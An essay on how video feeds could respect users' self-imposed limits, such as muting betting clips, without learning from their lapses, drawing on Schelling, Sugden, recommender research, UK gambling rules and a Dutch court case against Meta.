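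By Friday the viewer has experienced both the clips and the tiredness, and wishes they had gone to bed. Schelling's lectures give a reason to doubt that this wish settles the matter. They open with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*, in which Captain Ahab begs his sailors not to let the blacksmith cauterize the stump of his leg. They hold him down, and he later bears them no grudge. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, but the man who bears no grudge is no longer in pain. Schelling wonders whether, after thanking the people who burned him, he would take back his thanks if he learned that his other leg needed the same treatment.

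Regretting a lapse can be easy for the same reason that setting a limit can be: the user gives up nothing at that moment. A viewer who wishes on Friday morning that they had slept has already watched the clips. Their regret still has some value, but a survey sent that morning is not a neutral way to decide between the limit and the lapse.

### The objection to a true self

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize behavioral economists for looking beneath shifting opinions like these for what a person really wants. The economists treat departures from rational choice as errors, then try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They consider this picture psychologically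 and philosophically unsound. In the viewer's case, setting aside tiredness, boredom and love of sport might leave no preference about betting clips to find.

Sugden (2016) raises a related objection to nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend nudges toward healthy living as making people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden argues that they switch between two meanings of this phrase. One applies to many cases but no longer rules out paternalism. The other means that people really want to make the choices they are nudged toward, which is true of far fewer people than Thaler and Sunstein have in mind.

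On a University of Nottingham blog, Sugden (2016) adds that people with unhealthy habits may believe that the experts' advice ignores their circumstances, not that they have a self-control problem. Sunstein (2024) replies that strong majorities in countries including the United States, Britain, Germany and Italy endorse nudges toward healthy lifestyles. That is useful evidence about public opinion, but a contented smoker can approve of warning labels without wanting to quit.

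A self-imposed limit is better evidence than a poll and less vulnerable to Sugden's objection. The viewer set the limit, so nobody had to imagine the viewer's better self. The objection becomes stronger when a company infers more than the limit states. If someone mutes betting and the platform infers that they would "really" prefer documentaries, it has started to imagine a better self for them.

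*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues for judging people's welfare by their informed preferences and answers several objections, including the objection that true preferences presuppose an inner agent. Asking what the viewer would choose if they knew how Friday would feel doesn't require supposing that there is a second, wiser viewer inside them.

Sugden instead proposes valuing people's opportunities, on the assumption that they take responsibility for all their choices, past and future. Such a person would consider Thursday's viewing as much their own choice as Monday's limit, and would have little use for a limit. Lever argues that this view of people is inconsistent with Sugden's own test for self-control problems. It also doesn't describe the viewer, who chose to set a limit.

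### Why Monday should bind Thursday

Schelling suggests that when a person's wishes alternate, both selves can be authentic, and that the problem is to treat them fairly rather than to identify a true self. This leaves the question of why the self who sets the limit should have any power over the one who breaks it.

The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Schelling cites, sees a reason to regard the planning self as the authentic one: typically, it plans ahead to restrain the other self, while the other is absorbed in the present. This fits the viewer well, since on Thursday night they weren't plotting to make next week's viewing easier. But planning can serve bad ends. People who starve themselves to be thin may plan with great care, and Schelling doubts that a bystander should always take the planner's side.

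Another answer is that the contest is uneven. Schelling (1978) observes in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* that the "straight" self may be in command most of the time, while the wayward one needs only occasional control to ruin the plan. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, describe one way a lapse can do this. People remember their past motives imperfectly, so they judge their willpower by what they did. A lapse then sets a precedent that makes the next limit harder to keep. The viewer may therefore conclude from Thursday's lapse, much as the recommender does, that they are someone who watches betting clips.

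But there are good reasons not to give earlier selves too much power. American law enforces many promises to other people but not a vow to oneself. Schelling explains that a weight-loss resort has to let a guest leave, even if the guest asked in advance to be kept there. He thinks the law might cautiously experiment with enforcing such vows, but he lists several dangers. People may make them in a passing mood, learn something that changes their minds, or face an emergency. An employer or a spouse may pressure them into a "voluntary" restriction. He also thinks some attempts to quit smoking are so likely to fail that giving in is better than pursuing them.

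These are strong reasons to let people break their limits, but much weaker reasons for a recommender to learn from the lapses. The resort has to let the guest walk out to buy a cake, though it needn't conclude that the guest would like cake at every meal.

The argument for counting lapses confuses choosing to watch something now with wanting to be shown it later. When the viewer watched betting clips on Thursday night, they made a choice about that night and expressed no view about Friday's feed. In Shefrin and Thaler's model, the doer who made that choice couldn't have had a view about Friday, because a doer cares only about its own period. The planner does care about Friday, and the viewer has already used the "not interested" taps to say what they want the feed to do. So even if we respect both selves equally, the lapse and the limit conflict only over Thursday, which is over by the time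 the feed chooses Friday's clips.

A feed can give less weight to lapses and still learn from what people watch. When someone watches ten cooking videos and hasn't said they want fewer, it is reasonable to guess that they would like more. If they have set a limit on cooking videos, the same viewing should count for less. It should still count for something, because repeated viewing may show that the limit is out of date.

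How soon a decision takes effect is a clue to how seriously to take it. Shefrin and Thaler describe Strotz's view that people can be trusted to decide how much to save if the plan starts a couple of years from now. He worried about choices that bring immediate satisfaction and later drawbacks. By this test, a viewer who raises a cap starting tomorrow has probably thought about it, since they gain nothing tonight, while one who raises it halfway through a clip may not have. The test can be wrong, because a person can have an excellent reason to change a limit immediately.

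### Five hard cases

Sometimes setting the limit is the impulsive act. A football fan whose team has just lost a final angrily mutes the club's name. This brings immediate relief, but the fan later misses news they would have enjoyed. Schelling counts anger among the moods that let one value crowd out all the others, and he would want to guard against commitments made in such moods. If the fan searches for the club a few days later, it is more likely that they have cooled down than that they have lapsed.

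But a bad day can also make a problem clear. Someone who blocks betting content the morning after losing $200 may understand their situation better than they have in months. When a user sets a limit, the platform has no way to distinguish a passing mood from a clearer view of the problem. It can apply the limit immediately either way, because the user asked for it and can undo it, while treating it as weak evidence of what the user will want next month until the mood has passed.

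An exception to a user's limit makes sense for urgent news. Suppose someone who finds disaster coverage upsetting mutes the word "wildfire", and six months later a fire approaches their town. A filter that matches words literally would hide the evacuation notice. Neither the planner nor the doer would want that, because the limit was never meant for this situation. Missing the notice could be fatal, while seeing an unwanted post would be briefly unpleasant. The exception should be narrow, because if a platform could call any popular story urgent, the mute would soon block very little.

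During the fire, the user may read 50 posts about it. A recommender that then filled the feed with posts about fires in other countries would make the same mistake as with the betting clips. When the emergency is over, the limit should be the same as the one the user set.

In the next case, a user overrides a 30-minute cap to answer a friend who needs help, on an app that has both messages and a feed. This is a lapse, because the user hasn't given up the cap, but it is probably one they would have approved of when they set it. After replying, they watch clips for another 20 minutes. The friend's need doesn't justify the clips, which look more like what Schelling calls captivation, the state of being glued to a television or a puzzle. A platform that judged the whole visit by how it began would misjudge the time spent on clips.

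In *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, Schelling (1984) advises people making rules for themselves to use bright lines and "Permit no exceptions". Bénabou and Tirole's theory helps explain why, since each exception can become a precedent and the next excuse may be weaker. But when helping a friend in trouble would require an exception, following this advice would sacrifice a lot to keep an unbroken record.

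The fourth case is easier to judge than to detect. Someone who blocked a video app in January thinks about it for months and decides in June that the block has served its purpose. Schelling mentions a smoker who renounces tobacco and then learns that it doesn't harm them. It would be perverse to hold such people to their earlier decision, because the planner has changed the plan. Once the user has lifted the limit, what they watch should count as usual. But lifting it doesn't mean they want January's feed back or have unmuted the topics they muted then. If an outside tool enforced the block, the platform may not know that it was set or lifted.

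A viewer capped the app at 30 minutes, tapped "not interested" on betting clips, and watched ten of them on Thursday. The cap is weaker evidence of what the viewer wants than the taps are. It might have been an experiment or a rough budget, and the platform probably doesn't know about it. The taps are much better evidence than most resolutions because the viewer made them with a betting clip on the screen. More than once, the viewer felt some of the temptation and still rejected the clip.

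The viewer should be free to watch the clips on Thursday. Friday's feed should depend on which error would be worse. In the earlier illustrative calculation, there was a 63 percent chance that the viewer still wanted the limit after breaking it one evening. Keeping the limit is therefore better unless wrongly keeping it does more than 1.7 times as much harm as wrongly dropping it (0.63 ÷ 0.37). Wrongly dropping it seems worse. If the viewer has taken a job with a sports broadcaster, they can search for betting news or follow an account in a minute. If they still want to avoid the clips, they would have to reject them all over again, on evenings when they find it hardest.

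But if the viewer breaks the limit three evenings in a row, the same calculation gives a 24 percent chance that they still want it. Keeping the limit would then be justified only if wrongly dropping it did more than three times as much harm as wrongly keeping it. A limit can therefore outrank one lapse but not necessarily several, provided that the platform hasn't been adding betting clips to the feed in the meantime.

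## Designs that keep to a user's limits

A platform that wanted a user's feed to follow the user's limit rather than their lapses would have to decide where in the system to apply the limit, what the model learns from a lapse, when to ask the user about it, how quickly the user can loosen a limit, and how long a limit lasts. Researchers have tested several ways to make rankings reflect users' wishes, and Dutch and British authorities already require versions of some of the other design choices. Nobody appears to have published a test of a live feed that learns less from lapses.

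### A filter instead of another score

The easiest place to put a limit is the ranking score, because it is already a weighted sum. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type requests in ordinary words, such as "Never recommend me war movies", and add one term to the formula:

New score = engagement score + w × match

Here "match" is the user's predicted satisfaction with an item, given the request, and w is a weight set by the platform or perhaps the user. A large language model rates sample items against sample requests in advance, and a much faster model learns to imitate those ratings. The system can then apply a new request immediately, even while gathering candidates.

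Suppose a betting clip has an engagement score of 0.9 and a match of 0, while a cooking lesson has 0.3 and 1. If w is 0.5, the betting clip wins by 0.9 to 0.8. If w is 0.7, the lesson wins by 1.0 to 0.9. But if a few lapses raise the clip's engagement score to 1.1, it wins again. (In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues combined the items' ranks rather than their raw scores, which worked better but involves the same trade-off.)

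A weighted sum can't guarantee that an item is never shown. Carroll and colleagues mention filtering by a threshold as an alternative, and this works better for a self-imposed limit. Before predicting engagement, the platform would remove every item whose match fell below a cutoff. Unlike X's keyword filter, this could catch a betting clip whose caption doesn't mention betting.

No such filter will be perfect. Suppose a platform gathers 3,000 candidates, of which 300 are betting clips, and the filter catches all but 15 of those clips, a 95 percent success rate. If the feed has 35 places and the model still predicts that the viewer will love betting clips, all 15 could appear and fill more than two-fifths of the feed. The platform therefore also needs the second design choice, which changes what the model learns.

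The filter will also remove some videos by mistake. If it wrongly removes 1 percent of the other 2,700 candidates, the viewer loses 27 videos, perhaps including match reports that mention the odds. Their loss hardly matters in a feed with thousands of alternatives, but the viewer can't tell that they are missing. A list of active limits would help, as would leaving search unfiltered unless the viewer asks otherwise.

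### A ceiling on unwanted videos

Some people reject individual videos without naming a subject, so there is no topic to filter. De Toni and colleagues propose capping the share of unwanted videos with a statistical method called conformal risk control. The method works with any recommender that has already been trained.

The platform gives each video a score and removes those below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, it takes past records that it kept out of training, in which it knows which videos users flagged. It tries different cutoffs on these records and measures the average share of flagged videos in the resulting lists. It then picks the lowest cutoff that satisfies

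n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here R is the measured share, n is the number of lists in the records, and α is the chosen ceiling. The terms with n add a safety margin because the records are only a sample. To promise a ceiling of 1 percent, the platform needs a measured share of about 0.9 percent or less if it has 1,000 lists, and a measured share of zero if it has 99.

The method then guarantees that the expected share of flagged videos will not exceed α. This holds only if future users and videos resemble those in the records and raising the cutoff never increases the flagged share. De Toni and colleagues also assume that people's dislikes stay the same over time. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average across users, so one viewer could still get many unwanted videos.

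The effect of a cutoff also depends on the score it uses. If the score is predicted interest, the cutoff removes the least interesting videos first. De Toni and colleagues give an example with four videos in which the unwanted one scores 5 and the others score 1, so any cutoff that removes the unwanted video removes all four. For someone who keeps lapsing, a betting clip could easily be the highest-scoring video. A platform can avoid this by filtering on the predicted chance that the user won't flag a video, then ranking the remaining videos by predicted watch time.

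Removing videos also leaves gaps. De Toni and colleagues fill them with videos that the user has already seen, didn't flag, and watched for longer than some minimum. This also assumes that people won't flag these videos the second time.

They tested the method on Kuaishou records covering 5,657 users and more than three million interactions, with lists of 20 videos and four scoring models. The reduction in unwanted videos met or exceeded every target. But when they dropped the minimum watch time for replacements, the method missed its targets because users flagged some of the repeats. Requiring any watch time above zero fixed this.

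Removing videos without replacing them sharply reduced the quality of the rankings. Replacing them reduced it less, but both versions lost new videos that users would have wanted. A ceiling of zero meant removing or replacing the whole list. All users shared one cutoff. People who flag a lot pushed it upward, so people who rarely flag lost more videos than necessary. Surprisingly, the two scoring models that learned from rejections needed more replacements than the two that didn't use them, probably because rejections were rare in the data.

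The replacement rule has a serious flaw when a viewer lapses. It would count all ten of Thursday's betting clips as safe replacements, because the viewer watched each one to the end and flagged none. A platform using this method would have to exclude anything the user had watched in breach of their own limit.

### Keeping lapses out of the training data

A filter doesn't stop the model from learning that the viewer likes betting clips. To prevent that, the platform has to recognize views that went against a limit. For limits set on the platform itself, it can compare the time and subject of each view with the limits in force at that moment. To do this, it needs a dated record of every limit, because a settings page shows only the current ones.

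A learning platform in India already keeps a comparable record. Students book two-hour study slots in advance, and the platform stores the bookings separately from its log of what they watch (Meenakshi, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026, *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity*). Students turned up for 86.8 percent of 1,862 booked slots but were active for at least half the slot in only 54.9 percent, so the number of broken commitments depends heavily on the definition. A software bug corrupted the platform's own labels for kept and broken bookings, but the researchers could reconstruct them from the raw records, which is a good reason for a feed to label lapses rather than delete them.

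The simplest policy is to leave labeled views out of training. But the model then won't adjust if the user changes their mind, however much they watch.

Alternatively, the platform could weight each view in training by the probability that the user no longer wants the limit. In the earlier illustrative calculation, that probability was 37 percent after the user broke the limit on one evening, so ten long views would count as 3.7. After three such evenings it was 76 percent, so ten would count as 7.6. These weights rise too quickly if the feed has been causing some of the lapses by adding betting clips.

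A platform can avoid both problems by keeping the views out of its training data until the user decides whether to keep the limit. It adds them only if the user lifts the limit. For a user who has changed their mind, the only drawback is that the feed takes longer to reflect their new interest.

Whichever policy the platform chooses, it would also have to leave the ten clips out of the recent history that a model like X's uses for its next predictions.

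Recording the ten views as rejections would be a mistake, because the viewer did watch the clips and a model trained on false records would make worse predictions. The platform might even want a separate model to predict when the viewer is likely to lapse, so that it can avoid sending a notification then. But the same model would be very useful to a company that wanted more lapses.

A platform could test this policy fairly easily by withholding data about lapses from the recommender for a random half of the users who set limits. If the policy works, more users in that half than in the other should still have their limits a month later and be keeping to them, without finding their feeds any duller.

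### Asking at a calm moment

A viewer in the middle of a tenth clip is poorly placed to decide whether to keep a limit. The platform could ask the next morning, when the viewer opens the app and before any videos load. It should let the viewer keep, change or end the limit, but any loosening should take effect only after that session.

The answer would be informative even if some people chose "keep" out of guilt. After three broken evenings, the illustrative chance that the viewer still wanted the limit was 24 percent. Suppose 90 percent of people who still want a limit choose "keep", as do 20 percent of those who no longer want it. An answer of "keep" would then raise the chance to 59 percent, and "end" would lower it to 4 percent. The platform doesn't need to do this calculation, because someone who chooses "keep" has renewed the limit and is entitled to it.

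However, the answer a viewer gives when calm is a poor predictor of what they will do. In the study by Meenakshi and colleagues, students turned up for 88.8 percent of slots booked on the same day but only 62.5 percent of those booked two days ahead. Only 16 bookings were made that early, but attendance clearly fell with earlier booking across the whole sample. If a viewer renews a limit and then breaks it three more times, the platform could offer a different kind of limit instead of asking the same question again.

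Frequent questions would also annoy users. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *RTS 12*, which sets technical standards on financial limits, requires online gambling sites to prompt active customers at least every six months to review their account and transaction records. Customers can ask for more frequent reminders, which also cover their limits. A feed could use a similar schedule and add a question when the user breaks the limit several evenings in a row. If the user ignores the question, the limit should stay in place.

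### Slow to loosen, quick to tighten

Under the same British standards, a site must apply a reduced limit immediately unless its systems fail. When a customer asks for an increase, the site must wait at least 24 hours, and the increase takes effect only if the customer then confirms the request. If a customer sets several limits, the strictest applies, so someone with limits of £10 a day and £100 a week can deposit at most £70 a week.

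With a 24-hour delay, users can't raise a limit in time to give in to temptation that night, which was also true in the 2020 phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues. But if a viewer asks for more time at 11:30 p.m. on Thursday, the delay ends at 11:30 p.m. on Friday, when they may be just as tempted. A feed could require a delay of at least 24 hours and let viewers confirm the change only during the day.

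A day's wait is reasonable for a deposit limit, which protects people from losing money, sometimes a lot of it. The same wait would be excessive for someone who has blocked recommendations and now wants to see a few more cake-decorating videos. Lukoff and colleagues tested a much gentler arrangement with SwitchTube, their alternative app for watching YouTube. They published the study in April 2023 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in October 2026.

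SwitchTube's Focus version opened on a search bar, hid homepage recommendations by default, and had no autoplay or related videos. The Explore version had autoplay, related videos, and endless recommendations. In the Switch version, users could move between Focus and Explore whenever they liked. Forty-six Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube tried each version for a week and rated their visits from 1 to 7.

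| Version | Median minutes in the week | Feeling in control | Satisfaction | Fit with own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 117 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Focus | 145 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Switch | 107 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Participants rated Switch significantly higher than Explore on all three measures, but significantly higher than Focus only on satisfaction. They changed modes a median of 8.5 times in the week. Some chose Focus for a practical task, such as fixing a flat tire, and Explore for entertainment. Others searched in Focus, started a video, then switched to Explore to see related videos.

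Lukoff and colleagues acknowledge that a toggle people can switch freely lacks the penalty for giving up that commitment devices usually have. They think it worked because it kept distractions off the screen at the start of a visit, so people had less to resist. Their explanation fits the argument for filtering before ranking.

Still, SwitchTube wasn't a hard test of self-control. YouTube's restrictions on outside developers prevented it from personalizing recommendations, and Explore added the word "viral" to every search to make the results more distracting. All participants also used Switch last, after a week with each of the other versions. With personalized recommendations, they might have found it much harder to go back to Focus.

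Temporary exceptions to a limit should probably take effect faster than permanent changes. A viewer could turn on recommendations for one visit with a tap, and the feed would return to its restricted mode afterward. Removing the restriction permanently would require a one-day wait and a confirmation. People would then be less likely to delete a useful limit just to get past it once.

### Limits that last

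A delay before users can loosen a limit is useless if the platform drops the limit by itself. Such automatic resets were the main issue in a Dutch case about feeds. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, such as a chronological one. Facebook and Instagram offered one, but they returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and on October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta.

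According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court said that choosing the non-profiled feed takes an active step, and it did not accept that moving around the app was "a deliberate choice to undo that selection". It also said that asking users to choose again every time would cause "choice fatigue" and infringe their autonomy.

The court drew much the same distinction as that between lapsing from a limit and lifting it. Users had made a deliberate choice, and Meta could not treat ordinary behavior as canceling it. But the case concerned how people move around an app rather than what they watch, so it doesn't determine whether a recommender may learn from ten clips that a viewer had meant to avoid.

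A Dutch court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices across sections and restarts, and to make the non-profiled option easy to reach in several places (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment of the multi-member civil chamber of 10 March 2026* (2026) upheld the order but raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days rather than 50. By then Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, though it said it still disagreed and would contest the finding in full proceedings. It has since asked the Dutch Supreme Court to check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, so the ruling may not stand.

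The case also provides some evidence of how much work it takes to make a user's choice last. Meta told the first court that the changes would be radical and take six to twelve months. It introduced them on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling, although technical problems would delay them until mid-March for roughly 4 percent of users.

A platform can respect a user's choice but make it unpleasant to keep. Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that people who chose the alternative feed lost direct access to features such as private messages. The Court of Appeal didn't examine this because Bits of Freedom hadn't asked for an order about it.

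Britain has a much stricter model for people who want to stop gambling altogether. Under the Gambling Commission's *3.5.4*, a code of good practice for online operators, customers can exclude themselves immediately. The shortest period on offer should be between six and 12 months, and customers should be able to choose a period of at least five years. When the period ends, the exclusion stays in place for at least seven more years unless the customer asks to return, by phone or in person, and then waits a day. GAMSTOP, a self-exclusion service for UK residents, has similar rules, with minimum periods of six months, one year or five years that nobody can cut short, according to its *History*.

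Locking someone out of a feed for six months would usually be hard to justify, because the feed may also include their friends' messages and their cooking course. The procedure for returning to gambling is a more useful model. On the phone call, the gambling operator only confirms that the customer has thought about the decision and explains the one-day wait. The operator doesn't have to judge whether the customer is ready to gamble again. A feed's operator could likewise ask users for confirmation without asking for a reason.

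Gambling companies also can't advertise to people who have excluded themselves. Under the Gambling Commission's rule 3.5.3, license holders must remove these customers from their marketing lists within two days. The Commission's guidance extends the protection to people whose chosen period has expired but who haven't decided to return. A feed company that followed this example would stop sending "we miss you" messages to anyone who had said they were taking a break, until they chose to come back.

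A drawback of lasting limits is that people forget them. Someone who muted a singer's name after a breakup may miss the singer's next three albums. The six-monthly review and the list of active limits are meant to remind such users of the limits they set.

### Privacy, abandoned tools and lost revenue

A platform can apply these designs to its own limits without collecting new data. Limits set in the phone or an outside blocker are harder, because the platform would have to learn about them. A record of when someone's self-control fails is sensitive, and an advertiser might pay well for it. Strict enforcement can also require a lot of data. For gambling self-exclusion, operators have to keep a register of names and addresses, as well as the card numbers they must refuse.

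A feed needs far less information. After a user overrides a limit, the phone could send the app only an instruction not to learn from the rest of the session, without revealing which limit the user had broken. If people could also send this instruction when they lent the phone to a child or looked up an embarrassing illness, it wouldn't reveal that there had been a lapse. Users should choose whether to send it, and the company should promise not to use it for advertising, though outsiders would find it hard to check whether the company kept that promise.

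Strict limits may also drive people away from the tools, as they did in the trial that blocked mobile internet for two weeks, but most of the designs here don't lock anyone out. A filter still allows searches, and holding back training data doesn't change what the viewer can do. The delayed increase is the strictest design, but users could choose the length of the delay when they set the limit, so anyone who expected it to annoy them could choose a short one.

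The commercial objection is harder to answer, because lapses produce views, which bring in advertising revenue. Bits of Freedom argues that Meta has an interest in steering people toward the feed where it can show the most ads based on their interests and behavior. Two studies suggest that the loss might be smaller than companies fear. SwitchTube's users spent more time in Focus than in Explore, and Carroll and colleagues found no loss of engagement when 19 users of the film site Letterboxd tried their system. Neither study measured revenue, though, and Lukoff and colleagues warn that personalized recommendations would probably have increased the time people spent in Explore.

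In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a reliable limit can bring back someone who would otherwise stay away, so a platform may gain some visits. Those visits probably would not always make up for the lost viewing. If self-control problems account for close to a third of people's time on these apps, as Allcott and colleagues estimate, effective limits would be expensive for the companies that offer them. Lukoff and colleagues argue for encouraging designs that support users' control even when they reduce time on a service, and suggest that regulators could provide the incentives. But, as Fabbri points out, it is unclear whether people would use the extra control.

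### The betting clips again

Suppose the viewer's video app had all five designs. On Monday, the viewer taps "not interested" on a third betting clip. The tap doesn't show whether the viewer objects to betting or to the presenter, so the app prompts the viewer to choose. The viewer chooses betting, and the app now removes betting clips before ranking. This limit appears, with no end date, in a list of active limits. The 30-minute cap is still in the phone's settings, but the viewer has allowed the phone to signal to the app when not to learn from a session.

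At half past eleven on Thursday, the viewer taps "Ignore Limit", and the phone sends that instruction. The feed has almost no betting clips, so the viewer searches for some and watches ten, and the app allows this. When the viewer also tries to remove the betting limit, the app offers to ask again the next day. It keeps the ten views out of both the training data and the history the model uses for its next predictions.

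The viewer had to search for the clips this evening, which is stronger evidence of a change of mind than watching clips the feed supplied. Suppose a viewer who still wants the limit would search on one evening in ten, and a viewer who no longer wants it would search on one in two. If the chance that the viewer still wants the limit starts at 80 percent, one evening of searching lowers it to 44 percent. That is uncertain enough to justify interrupting the viewer to ask whether they still want the limit.

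On Friday morning, before loading any videos, the app asks the viewer whether to keep the limit. If they are tired and annoyed about the night before, they keep it. The ten views then stay out of the training data, and Friday's feed is much the same as Wednesday's.

If the viewer has started the job with the sports broadcaster, they confirm that they want to end the limit. Betting clips can return once the 24 hours are up, and the app adds the ten views it held back to the training data, where they count like any others. The viewer has waited a day for the feed to change, but could search for betting news during that time.

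If the viewer keeps the limit but searches again on the next three Thursdays, the app could offer to hide betting clips from search results after ten at night. If the viewer accepts, the app should apply the change immediately because it makes the limit stricter.
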